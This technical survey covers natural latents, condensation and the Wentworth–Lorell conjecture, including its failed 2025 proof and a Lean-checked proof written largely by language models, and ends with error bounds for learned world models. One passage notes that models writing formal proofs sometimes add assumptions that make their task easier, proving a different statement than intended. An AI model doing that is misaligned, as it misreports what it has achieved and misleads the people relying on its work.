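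A different measure would not be enough by itself. Suppose someone uses the channel in only one case out of 1,000, and both strings are all zeros otherwise. The KL divergence falls to 0.05 bits and the total variation to 0.001, so Alice and Bob agree closely by either measure. But their latents still differ by 1,000 bits on average, because a rare disagreement can involve a huge amount of information. A theorem based on total variation would have to account for the size of the observations, or guarantee only that the latents correspond in most cases.

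Wentworth also proposes a particular latent, which is the set of new values obtained by redrawing each observation from its distribution given all the others. This resampled latent depends only on the agent's predictions, and under suitable conditions its errors are within a fixed factor of the best possible. For Alice, it almost always contains the string that was sent, while for Bob it is almost always noise.

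The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the strings. But the agents now agree much better about how the latent depends on the observations. Given the observations, the KL divergence between Alice's distribution for her resampled latent and Bob's for his is, on average, at most

n · D(P‖Q),

where P and Q are their predictions and n is the number of observations. Each new value adds only the agents' disagreement about one observation given the rest, which cannot exceed their total disagreement. In the channel example, the bound is 2 · 50 = 100 bits, and the actual divergence is about the same. Wentworth calls the bound mediocre because of the factor n, which he expects someone could improve. It is also a weaker kind of result than the translation theorem, since it does not let anyone compute one latent from the other.

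A third proposal is to judge both latents against the true distribution. If the channel works, Bob's latent is then a bad one, with a mediation error of a million bits, and the translation theorem applies without change. But neither agent can see the true distribution. Each can check only whether a latent is natural under its own model, and under Bob's model his latent has an error of 10⁻⁹ bits.

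Evidence can close that gap. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents, but notes that the agents could settle their differences by experiment, because they make different predictions. In the channel example, Bob only has to compare the first 100 bits of the two strings. If they all match, the odds that the channel works rise from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, and he will switch to Alice's latent. When the channel is rarely in use, he has to wait for about 1,000 cases on average before he can run the test.

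Some readers of Wentworth's post questioned whether the counterexample is a problem. One argued that concepts should change abruptly when the evidence favours a different theory, and compared the counterexample to two competing theories of how the brain works. A short paper with a decisive experiment can make researchers abandon one theory and its whole set of concepts for the other, even though the paper contains very little information compared with the brain. Another reader doubted that a realistic agent would look for one latent across both hypotheses, and thought it would more likely keep a separate set of concepts for each and track how probable each hypothesis is.

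This last suggestion works well for the channel. Alice and Bob consider the same two hypotheses and would agree on the latent under each, so they can translate hypothesis by hypothesis. A related result, which Wentworth later proved in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution…* (2024), is that a latent robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them. Neither Alice's string nor Bob's empty latent can be robust in this sense, because each is natural under only one hypothesis. But the suggestion helps only agents who are considering both hypotheses, and a scientist who wants a concept to remain valid under the next theory usually can't list the alternatives in advance.

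### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is a rival account of why agents might share concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares its aims to those of natural latents. In the summary given by *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), the theory claims roughly that data have a right set of concepts, which any agent will find by organizing the data well enough. Condensation tolerates some kinds of approximation better than natural latents do, but it does not protect against tiny mixtures.

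Condensation replaces the single latent with a collection of latents. Each latent belongs to the set of observations it helps to determine, and the latents that belong to an observation must together determine it exactly. The collection's score on a group of observations is the sum of the entropies of all latents that belong to at least one member of the group, each given the more widely shared latents above it. This score can never be lower than the entropy of the group. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every group, so describing any part of the data never requires information from elsewhere.

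*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good model has a latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape that all clusters share. A model that generates all 36 points from one large latent scores well only on the full set, because describing even one point requires the entire latent. The better model's scores are close to the minimum but don't reach it, because a few points don't determine a cluster's centre exactly.

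Any natural latent gives a simple condensation. For two observations, make Λ the shared latent and let X₁ and X₂ be the private ones. The score for X₁ alone is

H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) = H(X₁) + H(Λ|X₁),

which exceeds the minimum by the redundancy error. The score for both observations is

H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) + H(X₂|Λ) = H(X₁,X₂) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ),

which exceeds it by at most a redundancy error plus the mediation error. If Λ is natural to within ε, the condensation is therefore within 2ε of perfect. In the other direction, Gillen and Chiang collect all latents that belong to more than one observation and show that together they form a natural latent in the weaker sense, where all the observations but one are enough to recover it.

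Perfect condensation is as fragile as exact redundancy, because it requires every shared latent to be a function of each observation it belongs to. If every combination of observations is possible, no shared latent can carry any information.

Eisenstat's theorem for imperfect condensations is more flexible than the translation theorem. Information that belongs to one concept in Alice's model may have leaked into neighbouring concepts in Bob's, so the theorem bounds the uncertainty about one of Alice's concepts given a slightly larger collection of Bob's latents. The bound also includes conditional mutual information terms for any independences that don't hold exactly.

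*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes almost perfect condensation, which requires a latent to be recoverable from any sufficiently large share of its observations, not from each one. In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice from a collection of biased dice. No single sum reveals either die's bias, but many sums together can reveal the biases of all the dice. Condensation handles all the dice at once, whereas natural latents would need suitable blocks of observations for each die.

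If the latents in both models belong to clearly different sets of observations, Eisenstat expects the shared latents to match one to one. Without that condition, a small set of latents in either model still determines each latent in the other. In his example, two people summarize a random walk by its position at different times. A position in one summary has no exact counterpart in the other, but a few positions from the other summary determine it reasonably well.

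These theorems concern two models of the same joint distribution, so they share the main weakness of the translation theorem. In the channel example, Alice's model has one shared latent, the string, and Bob's has only private ones. Each model is within about 10⁻⁹ bits of a perfect condensation of its agent's predictions, but their shared latents differ by a million bits.

It is also unclear how many real systems satisfy the new conditions. Eisenstat calls his dice example somewhat artificial. He doubts that the colours in a visual scene would satisfy them, because the information in a tree's overall shape and in its branches overlaps at every scale. Magnetic materials near a critical temperature raise the same difficulty because they have patterns of all sizes. Physicists describe these materials with coarse-grained variables at each scale, and Eisenstat asks what his theorem implies about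 how two such descriptions relate.

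## Replacing a noisy summary with a function of the data

The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell requires a deterministic latent, which excludes good explanations such as the exact bias of a coin. In 2025 they conjectured that this restriction matters little, because whenever a noisy latent is nearly natural, some function of the data is nearly as good. They published a proof in August 2025, but two other researchers found a fatal flaw in it that October. Lorell posted a computer-checked proof in August 2026.

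### The conjecture

Suppose Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ to within ε:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε.

The conjecture is that some function Γ of the observations then satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X₁) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X₂) ≤ Cε,

where C is the same number for every distribution. C is therefore a relaxation factor, like those for conditional independences.

Λ can contain any amount of irrelevant noise and still satisfy the first set of conditions. If we attach a million fresh coin flips to Λ, none of its three errors changes, because the flips are independent of the observations. But H(Λ|X₁) rises by a million bits. The second set rules out such noise, which is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* can show that any two latents that satisfy it nearly determine each other.

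For two long runs of flips of the same coin, the exact bias has a total error of 1 bit, half a bit for each redundancy condition. Rounding the share of heads in the first run gives a function of the data. Wide bins leave more of the dependence between the runs unexplained, while narrow bins are harder to predict from the second run. A good compromise is a bin about 3.5 times as wide as the standard deviation of the gap between the two runs' shares. The second run then leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty about the bin, and the mediation error is 0.50 bits. The total is about 1.25 bits, only about 0.25 bits more than for the exact bias. The conjecture is that something comparable is possible for every pair of observations.

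### Why the exact case is easy

If all three errors of Λ are zero, we can construct the function directly. As with the intersection axiom, we link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it. The values then fall into separate blocks, and X₁ or X₂ alone determines the block. Exact redundancy means that P(λ|x₁) = P(λ|x₂) for any linked pair, so Λ has the same distribution throughout a block. The function we want is the block label, which satisfies all the deterministic conditions with no error, and anything else in Λ is noise. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives the main step as a lemma about "double Markov" conditions.

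This recipe fails under a little noise, because every value can then occur with every other and the block label is constant. A good deterministic latent can still exist. For the slightly noisy copy of a fair bit in the previous section, X₁ itself is one, with a total error of only 0.045 bits. The information in the block label is called the Gács–Körner common information, and *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out that it is discontinuous. An approximate theorem therefore needs another way to choose the function. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) concerns a related difficulty in algorithmic information theory, and leaves open whether an exact rule based on common information has an approximate version.

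### The argument of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture. Four months later they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof had two steps and a constant of 9.

The first step was to resample the latent, replacing Λ with a new variable Γ drawn from P(λ|x₁), which uses the first observation alone. Given X₁, Γ is independent of X₂, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. A companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed that the other redundancy error is at most 9ε. The same theorem would also cover mediation, with X₂ treated as the latent, because redrawing Λ from X₁ gives the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X₂ from X₁.

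In the second step, Wentworth and Lorell merged values of Γ. They first improved Γ until no error could be reduced without increasing another. They then argued that if two values of the improved latent can occur with the same x₁, both must give the same predictions for X₂, so merging them loses nothing. After these mergers, each x₁ is compatible with only one value, so the latent is a function of X₁.

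The trouble lay in the proof that resampling is safe. It began by shrinking the errors. Let a biased coin decide whether to report Λ or a blank. If the report is rarely a blank-free one, say with probability 0.001, both redundancy errors shrink to a thousandth of their old size, and so does the error after resampling. It would then be enough to prove the theorem for extremely small errors, where the KL divergence in natural units looks like an ordinary squared distance:

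D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 · Σ(√P − √Q)².

The square root of that sum is the Hellinger distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps connect the two distributions that the theorem compares. If each step has length at most d, the distributions are at most 3d apart, and squaring that distance gives the factor of 9.

### How the proof failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof hoping to improve the 9. After about 20 hours, they found that the approximation was invalid, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The approximation requires the ratio P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome. The blank reports make P and Q both small without changing their ratio.

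If a report is ten times as likely under P as under Q, the squared distance understates its contribution to the KL divergence by a third, however rare the report is under both. If the ratio is a million, the true contribution is more than six times the approximate one. The whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the neglected terms vanish as the report's probability under P approaches zero, but no faster than the terms that the proof kept. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought that the factor of P might be enough to justify neglecting them.

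Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with an error more than ten times the larger of the two original ones. Nobody had trusted such cases before. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar ones in their own searches and put them down to rounding, because nearly all the probability sat on a single outcome. One of the two newcomers spent a full day looking for a numerical bug before switching to software with arbitrary precision. (That software turned out to have a bug of its own, and occasionally lost precision without warning.)

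Wentworth and Lorell soon turned the counterexample into a family of distributions, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹¹, in which the ratio of the new error to the old ones grows without limit, so a looser constant would not have helped.

### Why resampling can magnify a small error

A simpler family shows the same effect. Let X₁ be whether a smoke alarm sounds on a given day, X₂ whether anyone calls the fire brigade, and Λ whether there is a fire. There are three kinds of day:

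| Day | Probability | Alarm | Call | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − 2s | no | no | no |
| Fire | s | yes | yes | yes |
| Burnt toast | s | yes | no | no |

A call shows whether there is a fire, so the alarm adds no information and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0. The mediation error is also zero. The alarm alone leaves one bit of uncertainty on the rare days when it sounds, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 2s.

Now resample Λ from the alarm. Whenever it sounds, a fair coin decides whether the new latent Γ reads "fire". On half of the burnt-toast days Γ reads "fire" although nobody has called. Someone who knows only that there was no call gives this a probability of about s/2, and the sound of the alarm raises it to one half. The new redundancy error is

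I(Γ;X₁|X₂) ≈ (s/2) · [log₂(1/s) + 0.44].

| s | Error before, in bits | Error after, in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0020 | 0.0052 | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻²³ | 20.0 |

The ratio passes 9 when s is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and never stops growing. (The original theorem also assumed that every combination of observations is possible. We can allow calls without an alarm on a far smaller share of days, and the figures barely change.)

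A commenter on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* identified the cause. The theorem's premises limit an average over the original distribution, but its conclusion needs a limit on an average over the resampled one. In the original distribution, "fire" never occurs with burnt toast, so how badly someone without the alarm would predict that combination doesn't affect the first average. The combination does occur after resampling, so it affects the second. The two air conditioners also went wrong because a small KL error was an average over the wrong model.

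If every value of X₁ has probability at least p given any value of X₂, the new error is at most 9 · (2 + ln(1/p)) · ε, which grows slowly as p shrinks. The Hellinger argument is sound until it converts back to KL divergence, and a standard inequality for that conversion gives this bound. For p = 0.01, the factor multiplying ε is about 59. Resampling is therefore tolerable when no value is very rare, but the bound has no single constant that works for all distributions.

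None of this refutes the conjecture. In the alarm example, Λ is already a function of the data because it always agrees with X₂. Resampling Λ from the call instead of the alarm would have left it unchanged. Choosing a different observation does not always work, however. If we put two such systems side by side, with the roles of X₁ and X₂ swapped in one of them, resampling from either observation fails.

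The merging step also has a gap, as an example with two bits shows. Let X₁ be a fair bit, let X₂ disagree with it 11 percent of the time, and let Γ be a separate copy of X₁ that is also wrong 11 percent of the time. One redundancy error of Γ is zero, and the other two errors are 0.21 bits each. If the August argument were correct, we could improve Γ and merge its values to get a function of X₁ that does no worse on any condition. But a function of one bit is either constant or a copy, and either one has an error of 0.50 bits on one of the conditions. The argument assumed that a latent that cannot be improved minimizes some weighted sum of the three errors. That can fail when one of the errors has to stay at exactly zero. Repairing the resampling theorem would therefore not have been enough to restore the proof.

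### What survives

Part of the resampling idea does hold under KL divergence. Let P be the original distribution, and define three others:

- Q redraws Λ from X₁ alone,
- S redraws Λ from X₂ alone,
- R does both in turn, so it redraws from X₂ the latent that Q produced.

Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

Wentworth and Lorell found the proof overnight with the help of a language model. It takes two steps. In both S and R, the latent depends on the observations only through X₂, so log(S/R) is a function of X₂ and Λ alone. P and S agree about that pair, so averaging under either gives the same result, and

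D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

Averaging the latent's distribution over X₁ given X₂ turns P into S and Q into R. Averaging two distributions in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q).

In the alarm example with s = 10⁻⁶, D(P‖R) is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ bits, below the bound of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The failed theorem concerned D(Q‖R), which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The two divergences differ only in their first argument.

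The two researchers hoped for a much more general rule, that the errors would stay within a fixed multiple of their sum for any diagrams forced on a distribution one after another. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples. The case they needed most, one redundancy diagram followed by the mediation diagram, passed their numerical tests, but they had no proof.

A rule of this kind holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as long as no step increases the distance between two distributions. Rischel and Weichwald used essentially the same argument for stacked causal models.

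Lorell's repair of October 2025 therefore replaces KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Write ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med for the Jensen–Shannon divergences from P to Q, to S, and to the version of P in which Λ mediates exactly. After resampling from X₁, the remaining redundancy error is the divergence between Q and R. The path from Q to R goes through P and S:

distance(Q,R) ≤ distance(Q,P) + distance(P,S) + distance(S,R) ≤ √ε₁ + √ε₂ + √ε₁.

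The last piece is at most √ε₁ because S and R are averages of P and Q. So the new redundancy error is at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²,

and a similar path bounds the new mediation error by (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the very constant that the original theorem had claimed.

For the alarm, the Jensen–Shannon error is about 0.62s before resampling and 0.56s after it, however small s is. However, the translation theorem relies on the chain rule for mutual information. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such rule, so small errors by this measure are not enough to apply the theorem to a latent. The theorem also covers only the resampling step.

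### Looking for a counterexample

Harwood and Gillen then searched numerically for the worst case. For each distribution of two bits, they compared the total error of the best noisy latent with that of the best deterministic one. The deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the noisy error.

We can reproduce the worst case by hand. Take two fair bits that disagree 11 percent of the time. A constant latent has a total error equal to the bits' mutual information, and a copy of X₁ has a total error of H(X₁|X₂). Both errors are 0.50 bits, and no other function of the bits has a smaller one. Now let Λ be a noisy latent that takes the bits' common value with probability 0.95 when they agree and is a fair coin flip when they disagree. Its redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each and its mediation error is 0.07 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The best function's error is 1.82 times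 as large.

For observations with three values each, tens of hours of searching found nothing worse than about 1.79. This was weaker evidence than the search time suggests, because the optimizer often got stuck in poor local solutions and the problem gets harder as the number of values grows.

The search also led to a possible line of proof. The latent can always be a constant, a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂, so the best deterministic total error is at most the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). If every noisy latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, the conjecture would follow. But a reader of their post saw that this bound does not hold in general. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a latent with zero error, while all three quantities equal k. Harwood and Gillen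 had no other promising route, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

### A computer-checked proof

It took less than a year. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The theorem that came out says that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

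I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

for every latent Λ, with C = 1,771. One Γ serves for all choices of Λ, and the constant does not depend on how many values the observables have. The original conjecture follows, with a larger constant. If each error of Λ is at most ε, the bracket is at most 3ε, so each error of Γ is at most 5,313ε.

Lorell did not write out the argument in prose and considered it unfit for human readers. But once the theorem was in Lean, other people could try to improve it without trusting one another's models. They lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson then combined the work of several contributors into a single Lean proof with a constant below 7. Olson proved that a factor of 2 is enough for observables with only two values, and also published that argument in readable form.

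Others looked for lower bounds on the constant. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, a little above the earlier search's estimate. Better examples raised the lower bound to 1.948, and one participant wondered whether the true constant was exactly 2. The bound then rose to 1.96. A computer calculation with exact fractions and guaranteed error margins proves that an explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points has a ratio above 2, so the best constant for the general theorem lies between 2 and 7.

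The result also extends to more than two observables, with a constant that depends on their number. The proof, which came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, covers both the strict condition, in which each observable alone nearly determines the latent, and the weaker condition, in which all the observables but one together nearly determine it.

### Checking that it is the right theorem

The kernel rejects false steps, but it can still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* says the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. The risk is greater when a language model writes the code, because models sometimes add an assumption that makes their task easier.

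One reader had a group of language models search Lorell's proof for tricks and compare the formal statement with the intended one, and the models found nothing wrong. Another read the definitions at the top of the file, which are short although the proof is long. The best evidence came from a researcher who had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's proof appeared. Deriving this version from Lorell's took only a few extra lines of code. The researcher then ran the result through comparator, a stricter checker that Lean's public benchmark also uses to verify submissions. Because a person wrote the statement and a program checked the proof, nobody has to trust the model's output.

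The many-observable extension shows that the worry was reasonable. Its first version correctly proved the weaker condition, but the person who prompted it had meant to prove the strict one and noticed the difference only when someone asked about the error measure.

Informal work with the same tools went less well. One participant prompted Anthropic's Fable for two weeks, and it reported a result like Lorell's. The participant then spent another week asking for a Lean version. The model found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, and the participant gave up without knowing how much of the argument was correct.

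### Why the errors have to be added together

The theorem compares total errors, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ as long as the sum of its errors stays within the bound. One participant wanted a cleaner result that kept the mediation error at Λ's level and bounded only the redundancy errors, but Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample.

Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ disagree with it with probability q. The latent comes from the same trick that the failed proof used to shrink its errors. With probability p it reports X₁, and otherwise it is blank. Its errors are

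- mediation: (1 − p) · I(X₁;X₂),
- redundancy: p · h(q) for one condition and zero for the other,

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with probability q. A deterministic rival must do at least as well on mediation. The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is slightly too much for any positive p. Any function that isn't constant has a total redundancy error of at least h(q). To see why, arrange the four pairs of values in a square, so that neighbours differ in one bit. Γ pays ½ · h(q) for each side of the square whose two ends it tells apart, and it is impossible to split the corners into groups without cutting at least two sides.

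The smallest redundancy error among the permitted functions is therefore h(q), which is 1/p times the noisy latent's error of p · h(q). With q = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the noisy latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. The constant latent is not permitted because its mediation error exceeds the target by 0.005 bits. The next best choice, a copy of X₁, has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the noisy latent.

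The failure depends on requiring the mediation errors to match exactly. A noisy latent can fall anywhere between two functions by flipping a coin, which a function of the data cannot do. If Γ may have twice the mediation error of Λ, the constant latent qualifies whenever p is at most one half, and the ratio in this family never exceeds 2. Adding the errors also avoids the problem, because the coin-flip latent's total error is a weighted average of the totals for the constant latent and the copy, so it cannot be lower than both.

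Opus 5 also suggested a stronger statement, in which the mediation error is multiplied by a weight on both sides of the inequality and one constant must work for every weight. This example does not address that statement. The Lean theorem covers the case where the weight is 1. It implies a bound for any other fixed weight, but the constant gets worse as the weight moves away from 1 in either direction.

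### What a readable proof would add

The theorem is informative only when its bound is below I(X₁;X₂), because a constant latent always has that total error. In the example with two runs of coin flips, the bias has a total error of 1 bit, and the runs share about 8.4 bits of information when there are a million flips in total. With C = 1,771, the theorem guarantees a function with a total error of at most 1,771 bits, which is useless. With C = 7, the bound is 7 bits, which becomes informative at around 150,000 flips in total. Rounding the share of heads gives a total error of about 1.25 bits, so even the improved bound is loose for this example.

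One person who helped lower the constant argued that only a nearly tight proof would explain much. If the best constant is close to 2, a proof that gives 500 must use estimates that have little to do with why the theorem is true. When another reader asked why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, Lorell had no answer but hoped a simpler proof would provide one.

Lorell would most like a proof that constructs Γ. The theorem shows only that a good function exists. For finite observables we could in principle find it by trying every function, but even for two six-sided dice there are about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to sort the 36 outcomes into groups. The August 2025 argument would have given a way to construct Γ if it had worked. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to use such a method on datasets, where noisy natural latents are fairly easy to find by looking for three variables such that each makes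 the other two nearly independent. For each such triple, they planned to compute the function the variables have in common. They now know this function exists, but they still have no efficient general method for computing it.

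## Learned world models that predict many steps ahead and at several levels

Engineers who build robots usually train a neural network to summarize their data and, at the same time, to predict how the summary will change. They call this network a learned world model. A robot can use it to simulate actions before taking them, but the plan will fail if the model's errors grow too much over the predicted steps.

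*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a typical design. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. A transition model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. To plan, the robot's software encodes the current image and an image of the goal, tries many action sequences in the model, and picks the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. Some designs add an upper level that predicts a second or more ahead in a single step and sets intermediate goals for the lower level.

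A learned world model combines abstractions in two ways. Over time, it uses each prediction as the input to the next, in a process called a rollout. Across levels, a coarse model approximates a finer one, which approximates the world. The additive law for stacked summaries doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that every layer predicts with the true probabilities.

### How errors grow over time

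*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) bounds a model's prediction error after n steps, using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a real object moves up or down at random by 1.00 metres, and a model predicts the same with 1.01 metres. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, but their Wasserstein distance is only 1 centimetre.

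The bound depends on Δ, the largest error the model makes in a single step from any state, and on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

Let δₙ be the error after n steps. To compare the model's prediction with the truth, consider a hybrid that runs the real system for n − 1 steps and the model for the last step. The model's prediction and the hybrid apply the same last step to inputs that differ by δₙ₋₁, so they end up at most K · δₙ₋₁ apart. The hybrid and the truth differ only by one step's error, which is at most Δ. By the triangle inequality,

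δₙ ≤ K · δₙ₋₁ + Δ,

and therefore

δₙ ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

| K | Bound after 50 steps | Growth with more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10Δ | levels off at 10Δ |
| 1 | 50Δ | proportional to the number of steps |
| 1.1 | about 1,164Δ | exponential |

A K below 1 gives the same protection as the contraction that kept Boyen and Koller's tracking errors bounded.

Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for linear deterministic models but can be extremely loose for others. In their grid example, K is 2 because a wall can block one of two neighbouring travellers while the other moves away. After 50 steps the bound is about 10¹⁵ · Δ, even if the grid is only a few cells wide.

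The hybrid can also run the model first and the real system last. K then describes the real system instead of the model, so Asadi and colleagues use whichever constant is smaller. But the first version of the proof needs information about the one-step error only at states that the real system reaches, while this version needs it at states that the model predicts.

### From wrong predictions to bad plans

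In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of its future rewards, discounted by a factor of γ per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its value is at most 1/(1 − γ).

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced, limits how badly a model can misjudge a policy. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R and its next-state probabilities by at most ε in total variation. Then

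value error ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and perfect reward predictions, the bound is 99, and the largest possible value is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve it to

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is 49.7 in this case. The original lemma adds ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has already misplaced most of it. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which model and reality still agree, which shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − ε per step.

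No tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions. If a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of breaking down permanently, the model undervalues the machine by exactly 49.7.

Planning with the wrong model can lose up to twice the value error, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. Here the loss could reach 99.5 out of 100. If ε is 0.001, the value error is at most 9 and the planning loss at most 18.

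Without discounting, the basic bound for H steps contains the term ε · H(H − 1)/2. This term roughly quadruples when the number of steps doubles, because each step's error affects the rewards at all later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this quadratic growth a major issue in learning models.

Asadi and colleagues give a corresponding result for the Wasserstein distance. If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, the value error is at most

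γ · K_R · Δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK)],

provided that γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, this is about 908 · K_R · Δ for K = 0.9 and 9,900 · K_R · Δ for K = 1. For K = 1.1 there is no finite bound, because errors grow faster than discounting reduces their weight.

### Why a low training error is not enough

Training usually uses teacher forcing, which starts every prediction from a recorded state and compares it with the next recorded state. This measures the average one-step error on recorded data. In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous prediction, which may be unlike anything in the data. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this for a model of a small drone, where the input at each step is the true state shifted by the model's accumulated error.

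Suppose a car's steering reduces any offset from the centre of its lane by 10 percent per step, and all recorded offsets are below 1 centimetre. If a model wrongly predicts a 10 percent increase, its one-step predictions on this data are off by less than 0.2 centimetres. But if we run the model for 50 steps from an offset of 1 centimetre, it predicts a final offset of 117 centimetres, while the real one is 0.005 centimetres.

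The bound doesn't prevent this. The real car has K = 0.9, but to use that value we would need the model's error at the offsets it predicts, where it reaches more than 20 centimetres. The recorded error of 0.2 centimetres is enough only if we use the model's own K of 1.1, and the bound is then 233 centimetres. (The failed proof about resampling in the previous section also relied on an average over the wrong distribution.)

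A guarantee based on averages is possible under further conditions. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, study an encoder together with a latent transition model. Let L_R and L_P be the average errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next latent state, over the states and actions that a policy produces in the real world. The average error in the policy's estimated value is then at most

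(L_R + γ · K_V · L_P)/(1 − γ),

where K_V limits how steeply the model's value estimates change between nearby latent states. If the rewards are exact and we use K_R/(1 − γK) for K_V, we get the bound of Asadi and colleagues with an average in place of the worst case. Gelada and colleagues again have to assume that γK is below 1, which they call relatively strong.

Their averages also have to come from the policy the robot will follow, but engineers usually choose that policy after collecting the data. Planning makes the mismatch worse, because searching for the best predicted outcome favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), long-range planning fails mainly by producing plans that are optimal in the model but infeasible or unsafe in reality.

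### Errors across levels

The simplest coarse level merges similar states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, compare states by their Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the value of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. If the Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, the best policy for the merged model loses at most

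2ε/(1 − γ)²

when someone applies it to the original problem. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 out of a possible 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 200 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is empty.

Computing exact Q-values amounts to solving the original problem, which defeats the purpose of merging. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. For N original states, the bound becomes

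2ε · [1 + γ(N − 1)]/(1 − γ)³.

With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006.

A hierarchy repeats the merging and also replaces single actions with longer ones, called options, such as "leave this room by the north door". Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that the best policy available at the top of n levels loses at most

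n · (κ + ℓ).

Here κ is the largest difference between neighbouring levels in the value they assign to the same policy, and ℓ is the most value lost at any level because that level cannot express a policy as good as the best one at the level below. With κ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.2, the loss across three levels is at most 0.9.

The losses of the levels therefore add, by repeated use of the triangle inequality. However, the theorem takes κ and ℓ as given, and they can be large. Lobel and Parr bound the loss from replacing ideal options with approximate ones at a single level. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in the discounted probability of ending in each state can cause a loss of 49.7 out of 100. The theorem also guarantees only that a good top-level policy exists, and a planner may not find it.

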